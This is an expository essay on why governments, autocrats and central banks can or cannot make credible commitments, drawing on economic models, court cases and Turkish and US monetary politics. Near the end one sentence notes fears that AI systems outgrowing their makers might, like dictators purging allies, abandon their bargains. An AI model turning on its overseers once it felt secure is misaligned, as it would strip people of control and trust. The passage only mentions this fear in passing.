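Elster's point about who imposed a limit may matter to a lender only because it bears on how long the limit is likely to last. A ruler who chose a limit because he feared his own future temptations may want to keep it, while one who accepted it under pressure has reason to escape it once the pressure eases.

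### An executive tests the limits

Under the US Constitution, the government can spend only money that Congress has approved. A president who dislikes a programme might still refuse to spend the money. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets him withhold funds for 45 days of congressional session while he asks Congress to cancel them, but he must release them if Congress does not agree.

President Donald Trump's administration used this procedure in 2025. In July Congress agreed to cancel about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting. In late August the president asked it to cancel another $4.9 billion of foreign aid. Much of that money would expire on 30 September, before the 45 days were up, so it would lapse if Congress did nothing, although money normally survives in that case. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, considers such late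 requests illegal, but the administration said the Act allowed them.

A federal judge ordered the administration to commit the money, but on 26 September the Supreme Court suspended the order for $4 billion of it. In a preliminary ruling, with three justices dissenting, the Court said that the Act probably barred the aid groups from suing. The Act does let the head of the GAO sue. A promise that Congress has written into law may therefore be worth little to its beneficiaries if they cannot enforce it themselves.

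In other spending cases, the Court ruled both for and against the administration. In March 2025 it left in place, by 5–4, an order that the administration pay aid groups for work they had already done. In April and August it let the administration stop paying education and medical research grants while lawsuits continued, saying that such claims probably belonged in a court that mainly awards money damages.

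Compliance was also mixed. In February 2025 a judge in Rhode Island found that the administration was still withholding some funds he had ordered it to release. In March, flights carrying Venezuelan detainees continued to El Salvador after a judge in Washington had told the government to turn them back. The administration denied violating his order, saying the written version did not cover planes already outside the country. In July the *Washington Post* found that plaintiffs or judges had accused officials of flouting the courts in about a third of more than 160 lawsuits with substantive rulings. These accusations don't establish defiance, but they suggest that disputes over compliance were common.

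The administration gave way in some prominent cases. After the Supreme Court refused in December 2025 to let it deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area, the president announced that he would withdraw the troops. In February 2026 the Court ruled that an emergency powers law did not authorise his tariffs. He obeyed the ruling and stopped collecting them, but he imposed new tariffs on importers under another law. This is consistent with *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, which predicts that a government will escape an inconvenient commitment by whichever legal route is easiest.

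While the president's supporters argue that his willingness to break rules makes him more powerful, Mechanick argues that it has made it harder for him to pass lasting laws and to win allies' support for military action. These outcomes have other possible causes, so they are weak evidence, but a dispute over federal grants to chipmakers shows how too much freedom can hurt a government. The grant terms let officials administer the awards at the government's discretion. This worried some applicants, who wanted courts to hold the government to the standard of reasonableness usual in commercial contracts. The grant office's lawyers concluded that the office had no authority to agree to this.

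## How can an autocrat make promises his allies believe?

Too much freedom to break promises can also keep a man from becoming ruler. He needs others to risk their lives for him, and he can usually reward them only after he has won. By then he holds the treasury and has little use for them until the next rival appears. If they expect him to cheat them, they won't fight for him, and he will lose to a contender whose followers trust him.

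Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models repeated contests for power to work out which leaders can raise an army by making promises. He concludes that a leader can recruit many more supporters if they can remove him from power.

### How many captains can a leader recruit?

In Myerson's numerical example, an island yields its ruler 90 a year. A challenger appears every five years on average, and whoever wins the battle rules. Each side brings captains, and fighting costs a captain 5. A leader with n captains beats a rival with m captains with probability

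nˢ/(nˢ + mˢ).

Here s is 1.5, so doubling an army more than doubles its odds of winning. Everyone discounts future income at 5 percent a year.

Suppose each side has 30 captains and so an even chance of winning. A captain on the winning side draws his pay until the next battle. Challengers arrive at a rate of 0.20 a year and the discount rate is 0.05, so pay of y a year is worth y/0.25, or 4y, to a captain who wins. With an even chance of winning, he expects 2y, and he will fight only if that covers his cost of fighting, which is 5. The leader must therefore promise him at least 2.5 a year. Paying 30 captains that much costs 75 a year, which leaves the leader 15.

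Once he has won, he gains more by breaking his promise than by keeping it. If he pays everyone, he has an even chance of surviving each challenge, and his 15 a year is worth 15/(0.05 + 0.10) = 100. If he pays nobody, he keeps all 90 a year but will certainly lose to the next challenger, so his income is worth 90/(0.05 + 0.20) = 360. The captains can work this out beforehand, so none of them joins him. A smaller army does not help, because twenty captains would win less often, so each would want more pay, and together they would cost 71.

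The result is different if both sides bring only ten captains. They cost 25, and the leader's remaining 65 a year is worth 433, which is more than he could gain by cheating. Followers can therefore trust even an unaccountable leader to keep a small army. How large a rival he can face depends on who reacts when he cheats someone:

| If the leader cheats a captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
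|---|---|
| Only that captain stops fighting for him (absolute leader) | 12 |
| All the captains hear of it and none fights for him again (weak court) | 16 |
| All the captains hear of it and he falls at once (strong court) | 38 |

The court is just a place where the leader's supporters meet regularly. If he cheats a captain, that captain complains or stops attending, and the others conclude that the leader will fall. Each deserts because he expects the rest to desert, much as citizens resist a ruler when they expect others to join in. With a strong court, the leader gets nothing if he cheats and 100 if he pays, so 30 captains can believe his promises. A captain who is paid has no reason to invent a complaint, since he would lose his income if the leader fell.

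Myerson then asks how large a following a leader would choose if he could bargain with all his prospective supporters before the battle. He calls a number of captains negotiation-proof if, when every rival brings that many, no leader would gain by bargaining for more or fewer. In the example the number is 30. Neither an absolute leader nor one with a weak court can recruit a single captain against an army of that size. Competition therefore favours leaders whose own supporters can depose them, unless a larger army brings surprisingly little advantage in battle.

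The captains might use their power over the leader to demand equal shares. Each new captain would then reduce the others' shares, so they would admit fewer. In the example, armies under equal sharing have 18 captains instead of 30. A king with a strong court can therefore raise a bigger army than a band of equals can.

The theory does not easily explain rulers such as Stalin, who killed many of the people who had helped him rise. Myerson treats such tyrannies as exceptions in which the early supporters misjudged their leader. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how the tyrant escaped the threat of being deposed. The model treats the court's power to depose a ruler as fixed, though real rulers work to weaken it.

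### Power gained in small steps

Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) models a struggle in which a dictator can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, and they try to deter him by threatening a coup. They see only imperfect signs of what he is doing, and a coup may fail, so they tolerate some suspicious behaviour. Each power grab he gets away with makes a later coup less likely to succeed.

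Suppose that an ally's position is worth 40 to him, but only 10 if the dictator is secretly moving against him. The ally would gain 50 from a successful coup and lose 30 from a failed one. If a coup has a 70 percent chance of success, it is worth 26 to him on average, so he will join once he thinks it more than about 47 percent likely that the dictator is moving against him. If the dictator has quietly put his own men in charge of the capital's garrison and cut the chance of success to 45 percent, the coup is worth only 6. That is less than the 10 the ally gets by doing nothing, so he won't join even if he is certain that the dictator is moving against him.

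Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can still threaten the dictator and "established" once they no longer can. The threat is often real. In a 2012 book he counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means since the Second World War. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32.

Carles Boix and Svolik argued in 2013 that councils, legislatures and parties help by making cheating easier to see. If a council regularly reviews appointments and spending, the ally in the example learns whether his suspicion is right. He can then avoid joining a needless coup against an honest dictator and move early against a dishonest one. Boix and Svolik found that dictators who governed with such institutions tended to survive longer. But the information is useful only while the coup has a 70 percent chance of success. At 45 percent, the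 ally will not act even if the council documents every breach. Boix and Svolik therefore expect these institutions to collapse, or never to appear, where the dictator is much stronger than his allies.

### A party that controls the jobs

A council seat may also be worth little to its holder. In *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Magaloni (2008) argues that a loyal ally who builds no organisation of his own is too weak to demand anything. The dictator therefore has no reason to give him anything, and the ally may gain more by plotting than by staying loyal. Her remedy is for the dictator to let a party decide who gets which office. Members can then expect better posts as they rise, which they would lose if they joined a failed coup.

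Her clearest case is the party that governed Mexico for about seventy years. Plutarco Elías Calles, a former president, founded it in 1929. He won over the other warlords of the Mexican revolution by ruling out his own re-election. Later presidents served six years and left, so an ambitious rival could wait for his turn instead of planning an assassination. Calles went on directing his successors from behind the scenes until one of them, Lázaro Cárdenas, sent him into exile in 1936.

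Magaloni classified 4,393 country-years of autocratic rule between 1950 and 2000. About 95 percent of single-party regimes lasted ten years, compared with about 75 percent of regimes whose ruling party let others compete in elections and fewer than 10 percent of military regimes. She argues that elections strengthen the party against the dictator, because unhappy insiders can leave and run against him without taking up arms.

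Single-party regimes also last longer than military regimes by Magaloni's year-to-year figures, but their advantage may be much smaller than in the headline figures. A single-party regime had a 95.0 percent chance of still being one a year later, and a military regime had an 89.6 percent chance of remaining military. If those chances were the same every year, about 60 percent of single-party regimes and 33 percent of military regimes would last a decade. Single-party regimes may also have had easier countries to govern, since Magaloni thinks that deep ideological conflict tends to produce military rule.

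### Posts that come with power

Many ruling parties depend on one man. Anne Meng, a political scientist who studies African autocracies, found that most ruling parties in modern autocracies did not survive the death or departure of their founding leader. In *Accessing the state* (2019), she argues that institutions constrain a dictator only if they give other members of the elite real access to state power, such as key government posts. A defence minister, unlike a member of a powerless assembly, commands people and money that he could use against the president.

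In Meng's model, a leader who takes office weak has to share power at once to avoid a coup, even if he expects to be much stronger later. A strong leader, such as the hero of an independence war, can refuse to share it.

Meng tested the argument on 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, from independence to 2010. She used features that an outsider can check, such as whether the constitution specifies who succeeds the leader and whether the same people stay in posts such as vice-president or minister of defence. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, a review of her book, Wescott (2021) reports that regimes with these features lasted longer, had fewer coup attempts and were much more likely to change leaders peacefully. Term limits mattered much less because they do not identify a successor whom others can rally around.

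Leaders who share power might differ from those who do not in other ways that affect how long they stay in office. Meng reduces this problem by comparing leaders who all started out weak. Those who created power-sharing institutions faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer. Some of them may still have been better politicians or had more reasonable rivals.

Powerful posts also endanger the ruler, since a minister who can enforce a bargain can also seize the throne. Paine studies this "threat-enhancing effect" and points to medieval France, where for centuries the kings were weaker than their most powerful dukes. Rulers who came to power through rebellion may face less of this danger. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine argue that rebel leaders have to delegate to their commanders to win, and that years of fighting together make their later promises to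 one another easier to believe. This may help explain why regimes founded in rebellion tend to last. But Mao Zedong, who led the Chinese Communists to victory in 1949, turned on many of his old comrades in the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s.

### China's rules after Mao

Two of Mao's chosen successors, Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao, fell from power and died before he did. In 1980 Deng Xiaoping, who became China's dominant leader after Mao's death, blamed the disasters of Mao's later years partly on the concentration of power and on leaders who held office for life. The 1982 constitution limited the president and other senior state officials to two consecutive five-year terms.

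The limits did not cover the two most powerful jobs, Communist Party general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. They did not restrain Deng either. He never held the top party post or the presidency, but he and other veterans forced out one general secretary in 1987 and another in 1989.

China's leaders added unwritten rules about retirement. In 1997 Qiao Shi, a rival of the general secretary Jiang Zemin, had to retire under an age limit of 70, while Jiang stayed on at 71. From 2002, leaders who had reached 68 by the time of a party congress stepped down. Jiang handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao that year but remained chairman of the military commission until 2004. Hu gave up both posts to Xi Jinping in 2012.

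In both handovers, the heir held a powerful post before he took over, which Meng's findings suggest is important. Deng had picked Hu a decade in advance, and Xi had joined the party's top committee in 2007 and become a vice-chairman of the military commission in 2010. Their posts gave other officials reason to cultivate them.

Xi did not prepare an heir in this way. In 2016 the party named him its "core", and in July 2017 it removed Sun Zhengcai, whom many observers had seen as a possible successor. The party congress that October promoted nobody young enough to be an obvious replacement. In March 2018 the national legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. *Kornai on the affinity of systems* (2020) describes the change as part of a deliberate move towards one-man rule, along with a growing personality cult and an anti-corruption campaign that selectively targeted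 Xi's opponents.

The repeal attracted the most attention, but the presidency is largely ceremonial, and Xi could have kept his other two posts without the repeal. The lack of an heir probably mattered more. Still, the limit was a clear rule, and everyone could see when he set it aside. His colleagues did nothing when he did. They may have lacked the power to stop him, or they may have wanted him to stay, and we can't tell which from the vote.

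In October 2022 Xi took a third term as party leader, at 69. The premier, Li Keqiang, and another senior figure, Wang Yang, left the leadership at 67, although the age convention would have let them stay. General Zhang Youxia kept his seat on the military commission at 72. Retirement now depended on Xi's wishes, so Zhang owed his position to a favour instead of a rule. By January 2026 the authorities had expelled or begun investigating five of the six officers who had joined Xi on the commission in 2022, including Zhang.

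### Loyal aides and bad advice

A ruler can also free himself from his elite by changing who belongs to it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) explains why a ruler might replace able people with less able ones, even though he suffers from their mistakes.

In their model, the ruler is sometimes vulnerable to a rival and can save himself with a burdensome precaution. He cannot tell when he is in danger, so he relies on an aide to warn him. The aide may hide the danger, hoping the rival will reward him. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable one time in five. A loyal aide earns 1, while one who hides a warning loses 4 if the ruler survives.

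| How often the aide judges correctly | Chance that a danger he detects is real | Reward that would make him betray the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 69 percent | More than 3.2 |
| 60 percent | 27 percent | More than 14.3 |

A competent aide is easier to bribe than a less competent one because he knows when treason is safe. The less competent aide stays loyal because he can't trust his own judgment about this. A ruler who would lose little by losing power can accept the risk and hire the more competent aide, but a ruler who expects his successor to kill him will prefer the loyal one.

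Repression makes losing power more dangerous for the ruler. Killing a defeated rival makes a challenge less likely in the next period, but it also gives the ruler a reputation that makes it risky for anyone who defeats him to let him live. The ruler therefore chooses less competent aides and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin call this a "degenerate autocracy". They show that it can always sustain itself, because a leader who expects to be killed if he loses has no reason to spare his rivals. Under some conditions, a milder pattern can also last, in which losers survive and may return to power. Deng, for example, came back after falling from power under Mao.

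Egorov and Sonin present this as a theory of how dictators control others and do not model power-sharing directly. But they point out that a ruler who depends on someone's private information is in effect sharing power with him. The ruler takes that power back by appointing people who know less. The new aides are also bad at enforcing any bargain, since they cannot judge when a coup would succeed.

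The evidence for the theory is mixed. Egorov and Sonin cite research showing that autocrats pursue worse policies towards the end of their rule. Francisco Franco's government in Spain brought in capable economic reformers in 1957–59, after nearly two decades in power, but repression had fallen sharply by then, as the theory would predict. The evidence on Vladimir Putin, the case in their paper's title, is mostly anecdotal. He gave senior government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards and ignored experts who doubted his plan to invade Ukraine in 2022. But elected governments also misjudge wars. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that the United States badly underestimated the cost of occupying Iraq after 2003.

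## Can a government give up its own control of money?

A government that wants people to trust its money can hand control of interest rates to an independent central bank, which will refuse the government's demands. The bank sets rates, and so influences how fast prices rise, without taking orders from ministers. The idea spread quickly near the end of the twentieth century. *The fallacies of central bank independence* (Forder, 2022) treats the Bank of England Act 1998 as the practical end of a worldwide revolution.

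### Why nobody believes a promise of stable prices

Suppose workers and employers agree on wages for the coming year, expecting prices to stay the same. If the government then creates more money and prices rise by 4 percent, wages buy less and labour becomes cheaper for firms, so they hire more people. The surprise also reduces the real value of the government's debts, because it owes fixed sums. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the US public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so each percentage point of surprise inflation saved the government about $10 billion. Lenders lose as they would in a partial default, but no court would find a breach, since the government still pays every dollar it promised.

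Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the general argument in 1977, and it made time inconsistency a central idea in economics. In one of their examples, the government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. But once houses are there, it will want to protect them. People know this, so they build. A promise of stable prices fails in the same way, because the government will want to break it once people have signed their contracts.

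Barro and Gordon turned this into a simple model. With numbers chosen for illustration, the country's loss in any year is

π² − 8(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation in percent and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they set wages. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster than inflation itself. The second is the benefit of a surprise.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
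|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Government springs a surprise | 0 | 4 | 16 − 32 = −16 |
| People see it coming | 4 | 4 | 16 − 0 = 16 |
| Government holds prices steady anyway | 4 | 0 | 0 + 32 = 32 |

At 4 percent, a little more inflation would do as much harm as good, so 4 percent is the government's best choice whatever people expect. People can work this out, so they expect 4 percent and write it into their wages. The country then has inflation with no gain in output, because nobody is surprised. The government can't just stop, because if it holds prices steady when wages already allow for 4 percent inflation, labour becomes too expensive and firms lay people off.

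The government in this model has the same aims as a typical citizen, so it is neither greedy nor foolish. It would still be better off if it could not choose its own monetary policy.

Could the fear of losing people's trust restrain it instead? Suppose that after a surprise, people expect 4 percent for one year and then trust the government again. Cheating gains 16 today and costs 16 next year, which is worth only 16δ today, so a promise of zero inflation is never credible. A less ambitious promise can be. The lowest inflation rate that the government would actually stick to is

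4(1 − δ)/(1 + δ),

which is about 0.1 percent when δ is 0.95 and 1.3 percent when δ is 0.5. A government that expects to lose the next election may have a low δ, just like a king who expects to lose his throne. If distrust lasts two years instead of one, even zero is credible once δ exceeds about 0.62. The model does not determine how long people will stay distrustful, which is a serious gap.

### A banker who hates inflation

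In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a "conservative" central banker, one who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Suppose the banker gives the harm from inflation twice as much weight as the public does. He will choose 2 percent inflation instead of 4, people will expect 2, and the public's loss will fall from 16 to 4.

The drawback appears when something goes wrong in the economy. Suppose a jump in oil prices does 6 points of damage, which the bank can divide between extra inflation and lost output. Suppose also that the public measures the harm by squaring each part and adding the two. The public would choose 3 and 3, for a harm of 18. The conservative banker chooses 2 points of inflation and 4 of lost output, for a harm of 20. A banker who cared only about inflation would take all 6 points as lost output, for a harm of 36. Rogoff therefore wanted a banker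 who was more averse to inflation than the public but still cared about output. Susanne Lohmann suggested in 1992 that the government should also be able to overrule the bank, but with a penalty for doing so, so that it would use this power only in an emergency.

Carl Walsh's solution, published in 1995, was a performance contract for the central bank governor. A penalty of 8 for every point of inflation exactly cancels the governor's temptation to inflate, so he chooses zero inflation. He can still respond to an oil shock as the public would like, because the penalty does not change how he weighs inflation against output.

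New Zealand came closest to trying this. Under a 1989 law, the central bank's governor agreed an inflation target with the finance minister and could lose his job for missing it. Don Brash, the governor, kept his job when inflation rose above the agreed range in the mid-1990s.

Most countries make their central bank legally independent. The law gives central bankers long terms, restricts the president's or ministers' power to dismiss them, and often forbids the bank from lending to the government. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve fourteen-year terms, longer than any president can serve.

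### Do independent banks deliver lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. They found no link between independence and how fast or how steadily economies grew. This supports the case for independence but fits poorly with Rogoff's theory, which predicts larger swings in output under a conservative banker.

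Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti studied 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. Inflation was lower where central banks had more legal independence in rich countries, but not in developing ones. There, inflation was more closely related to how often the central bank's governor was replaced. Argentina, for example, replaced its governor almost once a year. Legal independence evidently means little where the government ignores the law, although high inflation may also have led governments to dismiss some governors.

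On 6 May 1997 Britain's newly elected Labour government unexpectedly announced that it would let the Bank of England, founded in 1694 to lend to the Crown, set interest rates. Yields on long-term government bonds fell by several tenths of a percentage point, although the finance minister had raised short-term rates the same day. Bonds that compensate holders for inflation moved much less, so the fall mostly reflected lower expected inflation. This is a cleaner test than comparing countries, because Britain's voters and banks were the same as they had been a day earlier. But investors also learned that the new government was willing to give up this power, which may have made them trust it more, apart from any effect of the transfer itself.

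Later researchers have found that the effect depends on the country's politics. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues reported in 2008 that reforms reduced inflation most where leaders faced moderate constraints. Leaders under weak constraints ignored the reforms, and policy was already fairly good where constraints were strong. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found lower inflation where central banks had more legal independence, especially in democracies. Carola Binder directly measured political pressure on 118 central banks. Inflation tended to be higher after politicians pressed for easier money, according to the summary of her results in *Jawboning the Fed* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, 2026).

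### Does delegation only move the problem?

A government that can create an independent central bank can usually abolish it. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argued that contracts between governments and central banks therefore "merely relocate" the temptation to create surprise inflation. Under the contract Walsh proposed, a governor who creates surprise inflation has done what the government wanted, so ministers have little reason to punish him, and the public can see this in advance.

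The objection is weaker the longer a repeal takes. In the example, the government gains 16 from surprise inflation only if people still expect stable prices. If a legislature debates the repeal for a year, and perhaps needs a second house or a president to agree, people will have time to write 4 percent inflation into their wages. The government would then lose 16, so a slow and public repeal removes most of the temptation to cheat wage earners.

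The delay before repeal protects people only if their contracts expire before the government can act, so it does much less for lenders. Someone who holds a thirty-year bond cannot renegotiate when the debate over repeal begins, so a government with large long-term debts might still gain from repeal.

Governments may also benefit from leaving the bank alone. In a model by Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), a central bank that is tough on inflation improves the governing party's chances of re-election. They report that incumbents in developed countries won more often where the bank had a strong mandate to keep prices stable. If they are right, delegation is partly self-enforcing. *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure* shows that a rule can also survive without outside enforcement if everyone can see a breach and expects it to lead to worse policy from later central bankers. This is the reputation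 argument again, so it has the same weakness when a government cares little about the future.

McCallum also doubted that a central bank would give in to the temptation, because a banker who understands that surprises bring no gain on average can choose not to attempt them. Alan Blinder, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman from 1994 to 1996, later wrote that he had never felt the temptation in office. But he worked at a bank that was already independent, so his experience is weak evidence of how a finance minister would behave before an election.

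Another objection is that central bank independence may result from political support for low inflation. Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that between 1950 and 1989, both independence and inflation depended on how effectively each country's financial sector opposed inflation. A new law granting independence may not reduce inflation for long in a country without such opposition. Stasavage similarly argued that parliaments protect lenders only when lenders or their allies hold power in them.

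Japan fits Posen's doubts about laws, since it kept inflation low from the late 1970s even though its central bank was legally subordinate to the finance ministry until 1998. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* also concludes that legal independence predicts policy poorly, and that stable prices may depend more on how much a society values them. Palley (2019), in *Central Bank Independence*, sees the connection with financial interests as a reason to oppose independence, which he thinks gives those interests a permanent hold on policy.

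Posen's argument explains why countries differ, but it does not show that central bank independence has no effect. Bankers who dislike inflation need some way to prevent it, and an independent central bank may be that way. To test whether independence itself matters, we would need a country where the central bank lost its independence while most of the interests around it stayed the same.

### Turkey dismisses its governors

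Turkey made its central bank independent in 2001, after a financial crisis. Inflation fell from 68 percent that year to 9 percent in 2004, partly because of tighter government budgets. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believed, contrary to most economists, that high interest rates cause inflation, and in 2018 a decree gave him more control over appointments to the bank.

Erdoğan dismissed the central bank's governor, Murat Çetinkaya, in July 2019 and Çetinkaya's successor in November 2020. The next governor, Naci Ağbal, raised the main interest rate to 19 percent in March 2021, and Erdoğan dismissed him two days later. The lira lost as much as 15 percent of its value when markets reopened. Under Ağbal's replacement, the bank cut the rate to 14 percent by the end of the year and kept cutting it in 2022. Inflation rose from 16 percent in March 2021 to 85 percent in October 2022.

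Energy prices rose sharply that year, but they can explain only a small part of the rise in Turkey's inflation, because inflation in the euro area rose to just under 11 percent. The timing also counts against a strict version of Posen's view. The change in March 2021 was in who ran the central bank and what he was willing to do, not in the financial sector's attitude to inflation. Yet Posen's warning also holds, because no group in Turkey was strong enough to defend the 2001 law against the president.

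After winning re-election in May 2023, Erdoğan appointed a new team, which raised the interest rate from 8.5 percent to 50 percent by March 2024. Inflation was still about 31 percent at the end of 2025. In Barro and Gordon's simplest model, people trust the government again after one period of punishment. Turks had good reason to wait longer, because Erdoğan, who had allowed the higher rates, could dismiss this team too.

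### Can a president remove a Federal Reserve governor?

American law lets the president remove a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause", without defining the term. No president had tried to remove one until 2025. President Donald Trump wanted lower interest rates, and on 25 August 2025 he told a governor, Lisa Cook, that he was removing her over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. She denied the allegations and sued. In September a district judge ordered that she stay in office while the case continued, and an appeals court refused to suspend the order.

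On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court also refused, by 5–4. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority reached these conclusions:

- Courts can review the president's reasons and keep a governor in office while they do so.
- The president must first give the governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, though perhaps only in writing.
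- "Cause" requires something substantial, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.
- The protection against dismissal is constitutional.

On the same day, the Court struck down similar protection from dismissal for members of the Federal Trade Commission. It justified treating the Federal Reserve differently by pointing to the first national banks, which Congress had also shielded from political control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. For now, the Federal Reserve is the only exception to the Court's rule that presidents may dismiss senior executive officials at will.

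The ruling did not decide whether Trump had cause to dismiss Cook, so he tried again. In October he set up a "committee of inquiry" to hear the allegations. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that its three members are his chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and his appointee as head of another agency. In November Cook declined to appear, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026) reports that the hearing is set for 14 December and that the lawsuit is on hold until afterwards at both sides' request. If the committee finds cause and Trump dismisses her, the courts will have to decide how much protection the word "cause" provides.

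A hearing conducted by the president's own appointees may satisfy the letter of the ruling without making dismissal much harder. Even so, Cook was still voting on interest rates more than a year after Trump tried to remove her, whereas Ağbal lost his post overnight.

Trump has also been able to appoint people as terms expired, which requires no finding of misconduct. In 2026 he chose a new chairman, Kevin Warsh. But in September the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate under Warsh (Rugaber 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort*). The chairman has only one of twelve votes on the committee that sets rates, so a president who wants to control the committee has to replace several people, whose terms end in different years.

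### What investors made of it

If investors expect a president to take over the central bank, the theory predicts that short-term interest rates will fall, because he wants them lower, and long-term rates will rise, because lenders expect more inflation later. This happened briefly in July 2025, after reports that Trump would fire Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. Scheid (2025) describes falls in short-term yields, stocks and the dollar, while Morningstar's *Will Trump really fire Powell?* found that investors sold long-term bonds, which raised their yields. The S&P 500 share index fell 0.6 percent before Trump denied the reports about an hour later, according to Fortune (2025).

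The attempt to dismiss Cook the following month had much less effect. *How much do investors really care about Fed independence?* reports that the thirty-year yield rose by only 0.03 percentage points the next day and that share prices went up. When the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Powell in January 2026, gold rose and the dollar fell, but the asset manager State Street concluded that investors still considered the Federal Reserve's independence intact.

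Calm markets are hard to interpret. Investors may think independence matters little, expect the courts to protect it, or think one governor's vote makes no difference. The sharper reaction to the threat against Powell suggests they do care when the danger looks real.

Baretti and colleagues looked for smaller effects over a longer period. They used language models to search Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025 for public statements in which American officeholders pressed the Federal Reserve to change interest rates. Each call for lower rates reduced the near-term rate that investors expected by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The effect disappeared beyond three months, and expected inflation did not change. Investors apparently thought that politicians could win slightly earlier cuts but could not make the bank abandon its inflation target.

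The statements may not be the cause, since politicians may ask for cuts mainly when the economy already needs them. But the effect was larger when the Federal Reserve's board was politically aligned with the president, which is hard to explain if investors were reacting only to the economy. It was also larger outside Trump's two presidencies than during them, so the result is not due to him. Preliminary research by Frankovic and Karau, which Baretti and colleagues cite, finds that in his second term his interventions still lowered expected short-term rates, but now also pushed up the gold price and expected market volatility while share prices fell.

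McCallum's objection still holds in one respect. The Supreme Court's ruling protects the governors from the president, but Congress wrote that protection into law and can repeal it.

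## What happens to promises once the other side is no longer needed?

Many promises have rested on one side's need for the other. Philip II paid the Genoese partly because nobody else would lend to him on the same scale, and William III put up with Parliament because he wanted its taxes. Congress, similarly, will protect the Federal Reserve's governors only as long as enough of its members want to. A power shift, in which one side gains enough relative strength to reopen or ignore a bargain, can end such arrangements even if both sides made them sincerely. Some dictators, for example, purge their allies once they feel secure, and some people fear the same from AI systems that outgrow their makers.

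The side that expects to become weaker may foresee this. It then has reason to refuse the bargain or to fight while it still can.

### Why a declining state may fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon works this out for two states with no authority above them. Each understands the other's motives perfectly, and both know that war is wasteful. There is therefore always some peaceful division that both would prefer, but they may still go to war.

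Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a version that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose two kingdoms share a valley worth 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the valley's value and leave the rest to the winner. The rising kingdom has a 30 percent chance of winning a war fought this year and an 80 percent chance from next year on. Both kingdoms have a discount factor of 0.95.

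A war today would bring the declining kingdom 56 a year on average and the rising one 24. Both would do better if they permanently split the valley 60 to 40. But next year the rising kingdom could expect 64 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 40. The most it can credibly offer the declining kingdom is the whole valley this year and 36 a year afterwards.

| Declining kingdom's choice | Its yearly income | Value today |
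|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 56 | 1,120 |
| Keep the peace while its rival's chance jumps to 80 percent next year | 100 this year, then 36 | 784 |
| Keep the peace while the same rise takes ten years | 100 for ten years, then 36 | 1,234 |

The declining kingdom attacks if the change is sudden. It need not expect an attack itself. As Fearon points out, it fears the peace it will have to accept later. If the change is slow, its rival can compensate it along the way, and the offer is credible because the rival always gains more by waiting than by fighting. Powell shows that very patient states will fight if

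Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the jump in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the value that war destroys. Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side 0.2.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon thinks that in 1914, German leaders' fear of Russia's growing strength made them readier to risk a war but did not cause it alone, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise later.

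Similarly, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in 1939. The Finns cared less about the islands than about what Stalin might demand once he had them. A concession of this kind need not lead to war if it changes the balance of power only slightly, because the two sides can keep adjusting the terms. In Powell's version, if war destroys a fifth of the value at stake, the concession must raise the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

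A rising state can sometimes prevent war by limiting its own strength. Fearon reads the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" this way. A power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the problem. In the example, war settles everything because the winner takes the whole valley for ever. But many real wars end in a negotiated peace, and the loser must again rely on a promise.

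### Why the powerful cannot sell their power

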